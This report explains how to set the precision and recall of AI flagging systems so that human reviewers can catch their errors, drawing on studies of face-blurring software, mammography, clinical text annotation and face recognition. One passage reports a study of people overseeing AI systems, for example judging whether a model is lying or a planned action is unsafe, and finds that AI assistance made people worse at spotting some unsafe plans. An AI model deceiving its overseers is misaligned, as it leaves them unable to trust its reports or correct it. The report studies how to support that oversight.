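# Tuning the precision and recall of AI recommendations to complement human reviewers

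## Precision, recall and what a reviewer changes

Many AI systems only flag cases and leave the decision to a person. For example, a program might mark mammograms that may show a tumour, or lines of code that may hold a bug. Each flag is a recommendation to treat a case as positive, meaning that it contains what the system looks for. A reviewer then accepts or rejects the recommendation. Whoever sets up the system must choose how readily it flags cases. Flagging more readily catches more of the positive cases but also raises more false alarms.

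Software can blur faces in a video before a company publishes it. The software draws a box around each face it detects, and an employee then deletes wrong boxes and draws the missing ones. The developer can set it to box anything that faintly resembles a face, including lampshades and posters, or only what is almost certainly a face. Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023), in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, call the first kind of system "zealous" and the second "restrained". A single uncovered face can identify someone throughout the video, which is a reason to choose the zealous setting. But the employee will correct some of the errors with either setting, and deleting a wrong box is a different task from noticing a face that has no box.

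### Four counts

Each case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model flagged it and whether it is actually positive. In the invented example below, 100 of the 10,000 cases are positive.

| | Case is positive | Case is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 90 true positives (TP) | 495 false alarms (FP) |
| Model does not flag it | 10 misses (FN) | 9,405 true negatives (TN) |

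The abbreviations FP and FN stand for "false positive" and "false negative", the statistical names for a false alarm and a miss. The measures in this field come from these four numbers:

- Precision, the share of flags that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 90 / 585, or about 15%.
- Recall, the share of real positives that the model flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 90 / 100, or 90%.
- True negative rate, the share of real negatives that the model leaves alone: TN / (TN + FP) = 9,405 / 9,900, or 95%.
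- Prevalence, the share of all cases that are positive: (TP + FN) / all cases = 100 / 10,000, or 1%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 26%.

Medical writers use "sensitivity" for recall, "specificity" for the true negative rate, and "positive predictive value" for precision. The false alarm rate is one minus the true negative rate, or 5% here. It is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false, which is 85% in the same table. The two differ because the false alarm rate is a share of all negative cases, most of which are never flagged for the reviewer.

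Accuracy, the share of all cases that the model gets right, is a poor guide when positives are rare. The model in the table is 95% accurate. At this prevalence, a model that never flags anything would be useless but 99% accurate, as Google points out in its teaching material on these metrics.

### Moving the threshold

Most models give each case a score, and the threshold is the score above which the case is flagged. In an example from Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a spam filter gives one email a score of 0.99 and another 0.51. The filter flags both emails at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first at 0.95.

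Raising the threshold can only remove flags, so the numbers of false alarms and true positives fall or stay the same. Each true positive removed becomes a miss, so recall never improves. Precision usually improves because low-scoring flags are more often wrong, but it can fall at some thresholds if the removed flags are correct more often than those that remain.

Developers can also shift the balance between precision and recall during training. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) lists two ways to do this: showing the model extra positive or negative examples, and penalizing errors on some examples more than on others. Changing the threshold is easier because it needs no retraining, but it only picks another point on the model's existing tradeoff and doesn't change how well the model tells positives from negatives.

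### Why equal F1 scores can hide a large difference

Developers often compare models by F1, because it puts precision and recall into one number. The harmonic mean lies nearer the smaller of the two values, and it is zero if either is zero. Some researchers, as *F* (2020) reports, doubt that two such different quantities belong in one figure at all. For a system with a reviewer the doubt is a practical one, and it shows more clearly when F1 is written in counts:

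F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For a given number of true positives, one false alarm lowers the score exactly as much as one miss. Suppose two face detectors run on footage with 1,000 faces:

| | Restrained | Zealous |
|---|---|---|
| Correct boxes | 760 | 950 |
| Wrong boxes | 40 | 300 |
| Missed faces | 240 | 50 |
| Precision | 95% | 76% |
| Recall | 76% | 95% |
| F1 | 84.4% | 84.4% |

By F1 the detectors tie. The employee who has to clean up after them would not call it a tie: the restrained detector leaves 240 faces to find and 40 boxes to delete, the zealous one 50 faces to find and 300 boxes to delete. (The table has no true negative rate because an image has no definite number of places where a face is absent. Work on detection in images therefore tends to report precision and recall.)

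### The pull of prevalence

Precision depends on the model and also on how common positives are among the cases it meets. With recall R, false alarm rate A and prevalence P,

precision = R × P / (R × P + A × (1 − P))

The same model, with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, has a precision of about 95% when half of the cases are positive, 67% when 10% are, and 15% when 1% are. At 1% prevalence, the reviewer sees five or six false alarms for every correctly flagged case. To raise precision to 50% at that prevalence without losing recall, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

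Doctors have long known this effect from screening tests. *The value of screening in patient populations with high prevalence* describes a test with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity. A positive result is right 40% of the time at 10% prevalence and about 83% of the time at 45%. Sensitivity (recall) and specificity (the true negative rate) stay broadly stable as prevalence changes, according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, although the make-up of the population can shift them indirectly. Precision measured on a test set in which half the cases are positive is therefore a poor guide to how often flags will be right in a reviewer's work, where positives may be rare, while recall and the true negative rate are more reliable.

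### Better than the person, or better than both

These measures apply to a model, a person working alone, and the two together. Complementarity means that the pair does better on a stated measure than either does alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses the term this way for accuracy. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it formally as a yes-or-no property of an interaction on a given task and dataset, which depends on how the pair's error compares with the person's and the model's on the same cases. The choice of measure matters because a model that flags everything has 100% recall, which no pair can beat.

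A weaker result than complementarity is for the pair to beat the unaided person. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this augmentation, and use "synergy" for what this report calls complementarity. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the model alone 73% and the pair 69%, which is augmentation without complementarity. In classifying images of birds, the figures were 81% for people, 73% for the model and 90% for the pair, which is complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are more accurate than the model are also better at judging when to overrule it.

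The hotel pattern is typical. The same team's newest meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI. On average, human-AI pairs outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, pairs fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Results varied so widely between experiments that neither average predicts much about a particular workplace, but a report that "AI assistance improved accuracy" doesn't show whether the person added anything. Where law or safety rules out a model acting alone, though, the comparison with the unaided person may be the only one relevant to the decision.

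### The most accurate model and the best teammate

If the pair's result is what counts, the model with the best score of its own is not automatically the one to choose. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, made this argument with a comparison to tennis, where the top-ranked singles player need not be the best doubles partner. In their model a person either accepts a recommendation at no cost or solves the case personally at a cost λ in effort. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. If the person solves cases correctly with probability a, accepting is worthwhile when the model's confidence is at least

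a − λ / (1 + β)

With a faultless person, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the confidence cut-off is 0.75. The person ignores recommendations below it, so the model's accuracy on those cases doesn't help the pair. A developer can give up some of that accuracy to get more answers that are both confident and correct.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues retrained models with this goal. On hospital records used to predict deaths, a linear model lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, but the expected payoff for the person and model together rose from 0.694 to 0.760. That gain depends on the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. When the researchers counted only whether final decisions were right or wrong, the payoff fell from 0.800 to 0.765. They also computed the person's behaviour from the formula instead of testing people. The work shows that the most accurate model is not always the best teammate,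 but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Two later papers also support the argument. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, switched between two specialised models, each less accurate than a standard one, and found that team accuracy was up to 9% higher. They also simulated how people respond to advice, but used real data on human accuracy and confidence. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, showed mathematically that a more capable AI can make a person and AI less accurate together. This can happen when the person gives the AI's evidence full weight, already holds more than half of that evidence, and counts the shared part twice.

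### Two ways to correct an error

For a system that flags, the same reasoning applies to precision and recall. A reviewer can correct a false alarm only by rejecting it, and a miss only by finding it. These are different jobs, and people are seldom equally good at both. Let K be the share of correct flags that the reviewer keeps and S the share of the model's misses that the reviewer finds. Then

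recall after review = R × K + (1 − R) × S

The remaining false alarms are the ones the reviewer fails to reject, plus any the reviewer adds. If the reviewer sees only the flagged cases, S is zero, and the pair's recall cannot exceed the model's.

The two face detectors with equal F1 show how much this matters. Two hypothetical employees both keep every correct box and add no wrong ones. One deletes 90% of the wrong boxes and finds half of the missed faces, while the other deletes half of the wrong boxes and finds 90% of the missed faces.

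| F1 after review | Restrained | Zealous |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who is better at rejecting | 93.4% | 97.3% |
| Colleague who is better at finding | 97.8% | 92.8% |

Which detector is better depends on the reviewer. F1 does not settle the choice, because the zealous detector leaves fewer faces exposed with both reviewers (25 instead of 120 with the employee, and 5 instead of 24 with the colleague). With the colleague, however, it also leaves 150 wrong boxes in the finished video instead of 20.

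Finding a miss should generally be harder than checking a flag, because the reviewer has to search everything that is unmarked instead of looking at one marked place. In face annotation, correcting a miss can also take more work. Xu and colleagues observed that an annotator can delete a wrong box from a whole video in two clicks but may have to adjust a hand-drawn one across many frames. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that checking is easier on mathematical proofs in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They asked an AI model to judge either a whole solution or one specific error that someone might allege in it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of good from bad, the model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on single alleged errors. This gives the reasoning some support, but the result measures a model's performance, not people's.

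However, false alarms are not always easy to reject, and the difficulty can depend on the threshold. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained people pairs of similar faces that commercial face recognition software had scored as possible matches. The reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the different-person pairs that would pass only a fairly lenient threshold, and 21% of those similar enough to pass a much stricter one. A stricter threshold therefore produces fewer false alarms, but those that remain are harder for a person to catch. The reviewers also recognised only 67% of the true matches, so K can fall well below one. The test contained three times as many different-person pairs as true matches, which may explain part of that shortfall by making people more inclined to answer "different".

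## Deciding which errors to leave to people

No threshold removes every error, so choosing one means choosing which errors the reviewer must handle. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does if it survives review and how much work it takes to correct.

The more harmful error often takes more work to fix, so harm and workload are easy to confuse. An uncovered face in a published video, for example, does more harm than a blurred lampshade and takes longer to fix. In cancer screening, the two considerations can conflict. A missed tumour is usually worse than a false alarm, which favours high recall, but ruling out a false alarm may take a second examination or a biopsy, which favours high precision. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, advise designers of everyday tools such as autocomplete to compare the workload that each kind of error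 causes. For high-stakes systems, including cancer screening, they give more weight to the severity of the consequences.

### Accept, reject or solve

A reviewer can accept a flag, reject it, or solve a case that the model missed, which means finding the case and marking it by hand. Accepting a flag corrects nothing, so the effort of correction comes from rejecting and solving.

In video annotation, rejecting takes far less work than solving. The software joins the boxes around one face in successive frames into a track. Rejecting a track takes only the two clicks that Xu and colleagues counted, however many frames it covers, whereas the work of solving grows with the number of frames. At 30 frames per second, a passer-by in view for ten seconds appears in 300 frames. Even if the software fills in the boxes between two hand-drawn ones, the annotator still has to check that they follow the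 face.

Some flags are only partly right. For example, a box may lie half on a face and half on the wall behind it. In *Faster Bounding Box Annotation for Object Detection in Indoor Scenes*, Adhikari, Peltomäki and colleagues (2018) treat such a box as two errors. If the area it shares with the correct box is less than half of the area the two cover together, they assume that the annotator deletes it and draws a new one, so the reviewer spends time on both a rejection and a solve for the same object.

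Adhikari and colleagues also show how to estimate the number of corrections before anyone starts work:

additions = real items × (1 − recall)

removals = flags × (1 − precision)

They used these formulas to plan the labelling of 4,595 objects, such as chairs and fire extinguishers, in images of a university's buildings. An annotator labels a small part of the images from scratch, a detector learns from those labels and proposes boxes for the rest, and the annotator corrects the proposals. They estimate that this cuts manual work from about 13 hours to less than two.

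### A thousand faces

Suppose a video contains 1,000 faces, counting each track as one item, and a developer can choose between two settings with the same F1.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Misses | 200 | 50 |
| False alarms | 42 | 238 |
| Correction time if a rejection takes 5 seconds and an addition 60 | 12,210 seconds | 4,190 seconds |
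| Correction time if a rejection takes 60 seconds and an addition 5 | 3,520 seconds | 14,530 seconds |

When rejections are quick, B saves more than two hours of a job that takes nearly three and a half under A, although B makes more errors in total (288 against 242). When the times are swapped, A is faster by about three hours. The model and its F1 are the same in both cases, and only the time the reviewer needs for each task has changed.

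The point at which the two settings cost the same follows from the counts. Moving from A to B adds 196 false alarms and removes 150 misses. If a rejection costs r and an addition costs a, B is cheaper when

196 × r < 150 × a

or when a rejection costs less than about 0.77 of an addition. The figure belongs to this pair of settings, and another pair would have its own. A developer who knows the costs only roughly can still use it. If an addition clearly takes several times as long as a rejection, more precise timing will not change the answer.

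However, using one average time for both kinds of correction can reverse the choice between A and B. Adhikari and colleagues measured 10.15 seconds to draw a box from scratch on a still image and 5.20 seconds for the average correction, counting additions and removals together. If every correction takes 5.20 seconds, A takes 1,258 seconds and B takes 1,498, so A looks better. But they also note that removing a box is very fast. If adding a box takes about as long as drawing one from scratch, B is faster whenever a removal takes less than about 7.8 seconds. Timing reviewers' additions and removals separately avoids this problem.

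The table also leaves out the time spent inspecting flags. The annotator inspects 1,188 flags under B and 842 under A, a difference of 346. With 5-second rejections and 60-second additions, B saves 8,020 seconds before inspection time is counted, so it remains faster as long as each inspection takes less than about 23 seconds. Checking a boxed face takes far less time than that, but reading the code around a suspected bug can take far more, which is one reason code review often calls for the opposite setting.

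### Errors that survive the review

The example so far assumes that the annotator corrects every error. If the annotator finds only half of the missed faces, final recall is 0.90 with A and 0.975 with B, leaving 100 faces exposed under A and 25 under B. Correction time also falls, to 6,210 seconds with A and 2,690 with B, but only because the annotator corrects fewer misses.

An annotator can reach a recall of 0.95 under B without looking for missed faces, but would have to find three quarters of them to reach it under A. Searching means watching the whole video under either setting, so a company short of time could set the model to high recall and ask people only to delete wrong boxes. It would then have to accept the 50 remaining misses.

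Harm and workload can go into one sum if the developer expresses harm in the same unit as work. Let S be the share of misses that the reviewer finds, as before, and J the share of false alarms that the reviewer rejects. Let H be the harm of an error that survives, with a separate value for each kind. The average cost of one error is then roughly

cost of a miss = S × a + (1 − S) × H(miss)

cost of a false alarm = r + (1 − J) × H(false alarm)

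B is the better setting when a false alarm costs less than 0.77 of a miss on this wider reckoning. (The sum assumes that the reviewer spends r on every false alarm, whether or not the decision is right, and that reviewers keep all correct flags. The second assumption can fail, because people who have dismissed many false alarms may start to dismiss correct flags too.)

Suppose a wrong blur that the annotator leaves in is a small blemish, equivalent to 10 seconds of work. Then a false alarm counts as only 10 seconds on average, even if the annotator overlooks half of the wrong boxes. A face that the AI misses counts as at least 30 seconds on average, because the annotator finds half of these faces and spends 60 seconds on each. B is therefore better even without counting the harm of exposing a face, so the comparison doesn't depend on a debatable estimate of that harm.

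The answer is less certain when a false alarm that survives review does real damage. Suppose that either kind of surviving error does harm equivalent to half an hour of work, and that the reviewer finds half of the misses. Each miss then loses the equivalent of 930 seconds of work on average. If the reviewer rejects 80% of the false alarms, each false alarm loses 365 seconds and B is still better. If the reviewer rejects only 50%, each loses 905 seconds and A is better. A and B are equal at a rejection rate of about 61%. Rejecting a false alarm takes only two clicks, but that matters little if the reviewer often decides not to reject.

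### The video annotation experiment

Xu and colleagues tested this reasoning with professional annotators who were anonymising video. In this task, recall matters more than precision and takes more work to improve, so harm and workload are both reasons to prefer a zealous assistant. The 78 annotators, who included novices and veterans, worked 3,466 hours in total, or about 44 hours each. One group worked without AI, another with a restrained assistant and the third with a zealous one.

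Each assistant detected faces and followed them from frame to frame. On a scale from 0 to 1, the restrained assistant used a detection threshold of 0.8 and the zealous one used 0.01, which lets through almost anything the detector scored as even slightly face-like. The assistants also used different trackers, which link detections across frames.

Annotators with the zealous assistant finished significantly faster than those with the restrained one, and their finished videos had higher recall. The higher recall alone would be weak evidence, because users of an assistant that puts a box around everything start with high recall. But the zealous group also had to delete the extra wrong boxes, and they still finished sooner.

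In the second part of the study, Xu and colleagues removed the assistance for all annotators. Those who had trained with the restrained assistant now showed a negative training effect, meaning that their earlier practice had harmed their unaided work. This is surprising at first, because a restrained assistant leaves more faces for people to find, so its users should have had more practice than users of the zealous one. One possible explanation is that people learn from an assistant which faces to mark, so users of one that marks only clear, well-lit faces may learn to pass over blurred and distant ones. The experiment did not isolate that mechanism.

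The finding complicates the arithmetic above, which used the same S for both settings. A restrained assistant leaves its users more misses to find, and it may also gradually make them worse at finding them. If S fell from 50% to 40% under setting A, final recall would drop from 0.90 to 0.88. However, the second part measured people working without flags, and their search may suffer more or less when the assistant is still there. The result also matters to employers who use AI-assisted work to train new staff, or who need the work to continue when the software fails.

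### Threshold, tracker and reference labels

The difference in trackers makes it harder to attribute the result to the threshold. A tracker that loses a face behind a pillar and starts a new track when the face reappears gives the annotator two tracks to handle instead of one, so some of the time saved may come from better tracking. A cleaner test would run one detector and one tracker at both thresholds. Separating the two effects hardly matters to a company choosing between two finished assistants, because it would get the threshold and the tracker together, but it matters a good deal to a developer deciding where to set the threshold on a single model.

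The experiment also cannot show which threshold is best, because it tested only two, 0.01 and 0.8, which are most of the scale apart. A threshold of 0.1 or 0.3 might have spared annotators many deletions while barely reducing recall, or it might have missed exactly the faint faces that people tend to overlook.

Another difficulty is that the reference labels, the list of faces used to measure recall, came partly from the participants' own annotations. Such a list would omit any face that every annotator missed, so the measured recall could be too high in all the groups. The comparison could also favour the zealous group if its members accepted boxes on faint faces and those boxes were then used to help decide which faces count, because the group's recall would be measured partly against its own annotations.

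In another video task, a pilot study reported in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, 18 annotators marked where events began and ended and labelled them, for example as normal or abnormal. Suggestions from a fixed model cut their average time by 23% and made their labels more alike, but their agreement with a human consensus stayed about the same. Shared suggestions can therefore make annotators agree more with each other without bringing them closer to the human consensus. The pilot used only one version of the model, so we can't tell from it whether the suggestions should have been more or less frequent.

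Blurring faces is close to an ideal case for high recall because reviewers can reject a wrong blur with almost no effort, blurring a face by hand is slow, and a wrong blur left in place harms nobody. The result supports the general rule of leaving people the errors they can easily correct, but it does not show that high recall is the right choice for other tasks.

### A later test that points the other way

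No direct replication of the study appears to have been published. *Accelerating Clinical Text Annotation in Underrepresented Languages*, by Xu (not the Xu of the video study), Loftsson and colleagues, reports the closest later experiment, which involved a different kind of anonymisation. In it, 32 staff at Lausanne University Hospital marked names, dates, telephone numbers and other identifying details in French medical notes. A simple program based on word lists and patterns had a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.75, and the researchers deliberately degraded its suggestions. In each comparison, some annotators received suggestions and others marked the same texts without them.

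| Suggestions shown | Change in time per text | Boundary errors per text, without and with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| All of the program's suggestions | 33% less | 0.13 and 0.03 |
| Half of them removed | 34% less | 0.08 and 0.06 |
| All shown, 60% of them altered | 36% more | 0.03 and 0.03 |
| All shown, 80% of them altered | 16% more | 0.02 and 0.10 |

Annotators worked just as fast with half of the suggestions removed, although the gain in quality was smaller. Wrong suggestions slowed them down and, in the worst condition, also caused errors. Based on these results, a hospital should prefer a program that makes few suggestions and is usually right, which is the opposite of the lesson from face annotation.

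Part of the contrast comes from how Xu, Loftsson and colleagues introduced errors. They changed the category of a correct suggestion or shifted its boundaries. An annotator could not simply delete the altered suggestion, because the real name or date there still needed the right label. Each alteration therefore created a false alarm and a miss at the same spot, like the badly placed boxes in the indoor images. Lowering a threshold instead adds suggestions, often where there is nothing to mark, and leaves the correct ones untouched.

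The alterations were also severe. If about three quarters of the original suggestions were right, leaving only 40% of them unaltered lowers precision to roughly 30%, far below the 80% of setting B. Adding a missed item also takes less effort than in video. The texts were one to several sentences long and the annotators had to read them anyway, so someone who notices an unmarked surname can mark it at once, without following it through hundreds of frames. Rejecting a wrong suggestion can then easily take more than 0.77 times the effort of adding a missing one.

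The condition with the most alterations slowed people less than the milder one but led to more errors. Perhaps some annotators stopped correcting the suggestions. This is only a guess, because the two groups worked on different texts, but it would fit the earlier calculation, where leaving false alarms in place can matter more than the time taken to remove them.

### What users prefer

In 2019, Kocielnik and colleagues compared a high-recall assistant with a high-precision one, and asked mainly how people felt about them. The assistant highlighted sentences in emails that seemed to ask for a meeting, and clicking a highlight offered a shortcut to the calendar. Participants handled 20 emails, and both versions were right on ten of them. The high-recall version made eight false alarms and two misses, while the high-precision version made two false alarms and eight misses.

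The 325 participants in the final analysis tended to prefer the high-recall version. The researchers had expected the opposite, in line with a common belief among designers that visible mistakes annoy users more than hidden ones. Users of the high-recall version estimated its accuracy at about 71% on average, and users of the high-precision version estimated theirs at about 58%, although the true figure was 50% for both. Acceptance, a combined rating of matters such as usefulness and willingness to use the program, was 5.65 for the high-recall version and 5.12 for the high-precision version on a seven-point scale. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that people preferred high recall because misses take more effort to correct. A user can ignore a wrong highlight, but after a miss the user has to read the email more carefully and enter the meeting by hand.

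That explanation is plausible, but a heavier workload may also account for some of the dissatisfaction with the high-precision version. The emails for that version contained thirteen real requests, compared with seven for the high-recall version, so its users had more meetings to schedule in total as well as more to schedule without help. The researchers also did not report whether users handled the emails faster or more accurately with one version than the other, so it is unclear whether the version people liked more helped them do better work.

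### When fewer flags are better

High precision has the stronger case when false alarms take long to investigate, when reviewers tend to accept them, or when one that gets past review does serious harm. It also helps the case for precision if reviewers can solve the task themselves with little effort, as in the hospital notes.

Reviewers sometimes accept too many of a model's suggestions. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared experts' annotations of arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, with an expert consensus. The AI model that assisted them produced many false alarms, and on average the experts' F1 was no better with its help than without it. One expert used the model to check finished annotations and ended with the fewest misses of anyone, but that expert's false alarms also rose substantially because they added most of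 what the model suggested.

When the model's suggestions were available from the start, the same expert looked only at those and skipped the rest of the recording. Here J was low and S was zero. High recall still helped the expert miss less, and a clinic that cares far more about misses than false alarms might accept that. F1 does not reflect that preference. But a clinic that relied on its experts to filter the suggestions would have been disappointed in this expert.

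When police use face recognition, a false match that survives review can lead officers to the wrong person. Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers accept a larger share of the false matches that pass a stricter threshold. Stricter thresholds still lead to fewer wrong acceptances, because the number of false matches falls much faster than the share reviewers accept rises. Among a million comparisons of different people, about 900 score between the two most lenient thresholds in the experiment and about nine between the two strictest. At the measured acceptance rates of 8.5% and 21%, reviewers would wrongly accept about 77 from the first band and two from the second. Both counts are probably too high, because the researchers chose the most similar pairs in each band, but the gap between them is too large for that choice to explain.

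A strict threshold also reduces recall only slightly in this case. All four commercial algorithms in the experiment missed at most 1% of true matches at every threshold tested, while the reviewers failed to recognise a third of the true matches they saw. Those were the lowest-scoring true matches that still passed the strictest threshold, so reviewers would probably do better on ordinary ones. Even so, if a police force lowered the threshold to miss fewer suspects, the algorithm would find very few extra suspects, and the force might lose more than that at the review stage.

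The four algorithms performed comparably on their own, but reviewers accepted false matches from one nearly twice as often as from another. The rate at which reviewers reject one model's false matches may therefore not apply to another model, even with the same task, reviewers and nominal threshold.

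## Measuring people and model on the same cases

The calculations so far assumed values for S, the share of the model's misses that a reviewer finds, and J, the share of its false alarms that a reviewer rejects. A developer can get first estimates of both before choosing a threshold by having reviewers and the model judge the same labelled cases, without showing reviewers the model's flags, and comparing their answers case by case. Testing them on different cases would give the recall of each, but it would not show how often they miss the same thing. If a radiologist and a model each find 70% of tumours, together they may find anywhere from 70% to 100%.

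### Comparing answers case by case

*Screening mammography performance according to breast density* made this comparison for 143 breast cancers that a national registry recorded within 12 months of a screening mammogram.

| | AI found it | AI missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists found it | 79 | 21 | 100 |
| Radiologists missed it | 17 | 26 | 43 |
| Total | 96 | 47 | 143 |

The radiologists found 70% of all the cancers, but only 21 of the 47 (45%) that the AI missed, compared with 82% of those that the AI found. A reviewer's overall recall can therefore be far too high an estimate of S. Some of the 26 cancers that both missed may not have been visible on the mammogram, in which case no threshold or training would have helped.

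A second table, built the same way from the negative cases, gives J, which is the share of healthy women flagged by the AI that radiologists judge to be healthy. Positives and negatives need separate tables because in a combined table a change in one can hide a change in the other. If the developer saves the model's scores as well as its flags, they can rebuild both tables for any threshold without new judgments from the reviewers.

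The reviewers should work unaided at this stage because seeing a model's answer changes their own. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI systems, such as whether a model is lying. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the human one. On questions that the model got wrong, unaided people were right 36.7% of the time. When an assistant showed people three candidate answers with reasons, that figure fell to 20.6%, although accuracy over all questions hardly changed (from 62.5% to 61.7%). When judging whether a planned action was safe, assisted people recognised more of the safe plans but fewer of the unsafe ones, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

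Shi and colleagues could not confirm that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. Even so, a developer should treat an unaided estimate of S or J as provisional, and probably optimistic, until reviewers have worked with the flags.

### Flagging what either flags, or only what both flag

Two simple rules show what a person and a model could achieve together. Under the "either" rule, a case counts as positive if the person or the model labels it positive. Under the "both" rule, it counts as positive only if both do. Medical statisticians call these rules "believe the positive" and "believe the negative", as Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*.

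Let r1 and r2 be the recall of the person and the model, and a1 and a2 their false alarm rates. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more or less likely, then

recall under "either" = 1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2)

recall under "both" = r1 × r2

The first formula holds because the pair misses a positive only when both miss it. The false alarm rates follow the same pattern:

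false alarm rate under "either" = 1 − (1 − a1)(1 − a2)

false alarm rate under "both" = a1 × a2

Suppose a test set has 100 positives and 1,000 negatives. The person has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and the model has 70% and 10%.

| | Positives found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| Model alone | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| Either, independent errors | 94 | 145 | 39% |
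| Both, independent errors | 56 | 5 | 92% |
| Either, shared errors | 86 | 110 | 44% |
| Both, shared errors | 64 | 40 | 62% |

In the last two rows, the person and the model both miss 14 positives, instead of the 6 expected if their errors were independent, and they share 40 false alarms instead of 5. The "either" rule now adds only 6 positives to the person's 80, down from 14. Shared errors hurt the "both" rule more. With independent errors it raised precision to 92%, but now its precision is no better than the person's own, and it finds 16 fewer positives than the person does.

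To correct for shared errors, let C be the share of positives that both miss, minus the share expected under independence. In the example, C is 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.08. Recall under "either" is lower by C than it would be under independence, and recall under "both" is higher by C. The same corrections apply to the false-alarm rate, with C calculated from the share of negatives that both flag. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an infection in sheep, gives these formulas with C as a covariance.

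A reviewer who sees the flags doesn't have to follow either rule. An ideal pair would choose the right answer whenever one of its members had it. It would have the recall of the "either" rule and the false alarm rate of the "both" rule, which are 94% and 0.5% with independent errors, or 86% and 4% with shared ones. No real pair will do this well, but these figures set an upper limit. If that limit is barely above what the better member achieves alone, moving the threshold may still save the reviewer work, but the pair cannot become much more accurate until the person or the model changes.

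### How much errors overlap in practice

Analysts often assume that different tests' errors are independent, partly because test makers seldom publish how those errors are related, according to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*. Fanshawe and colleagues show how this assumption can mislead, using a stool test for bowel cancer that 1,309 patients took twice. The first test found nine of the ten cancers. If the errors had been independent, counting a patient as positive when either test was positive should have raised recall from 90% to 99%. But the second test missed the same cancer, so recall stayed at 90%, and the repeat added 48 false alarms. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, and repeating one test is close to the worst case for overlapping errors, since whatever hid the cancer the first time may still be there.

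People and models differ more than two runs of one test do, but their errors still overlap. If their errors were independent, radiologists and AI would both have missed about 14 of the 143 breast cancers. They both missed 26, so together they found 82% of the cancers instead of the expected 90%. The overlap was also large in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, which covers 454 cancers in women who had already had cancer in the other breast. Radiologists reading mammograms and an AI system both missed 145 of these, compared with about 85 expected. Doctors had found many of them by ultrasound or other means, so the mammograms may have shown little sign of cancer.

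In Shi and colleagues' data, the human and model answers were both wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. People were right and the model was wrong on another 12.7%, so an ideal choice between the two answers would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the model alone. Making that choice would require recognising in advance the questions that only people got right.

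A person and a model can have similar recall but find different cases. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI system with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 screenings in southern Denmark. With the AI's threshold set to match the radiologists' average recall, the AI found 1,292 cancers and the radiologists 1,291. But the AI found 126 of the cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, while the radiologists found 39. The radiologists found more of the cancers detected at screening, but this category favours them because their decisions helped determine which cancers were in it.

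A second AI model is a weaker substitute for a person because its errors tend to overlap more with the first model's. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, and 0.60 between those of two models from different companies. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether instructions could make models err differently from people in forecasting, for example by asking models to predict and correct human mistakes or to argue against human reasoning. Several instructions shifted the correlation, but it became negative in only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task. Giving the model information that reviewers lack may work better. That would fit the theory in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), in which the benefit of assistance depends on both the AI's capability and how much its information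 duplicates the person's.

### The accessibility audit

*Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) shows how misses and false alarms can overlap to different degrees. It compared two AI systems that check websites for barriers to disabled users, so its data illustrate the formulas but do not measure a person working with a model. One system used agents that could operate a saved web page, for example by pressing keys. The other was a vision-language model that judged each page from a screenshot and a description of its structure. The test set had 250 records, each pairing a page with one accessibility requirement, and expert audits had reported a problem in 78.

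| | Problems found (of 78) | False alarms (of 172) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 67 | 53 | 56% |
| Vision-language model | 52 | 33 | 61% |
| Either | 74 | 63 | 54% |
| Both | 45 | 23 | 66% |

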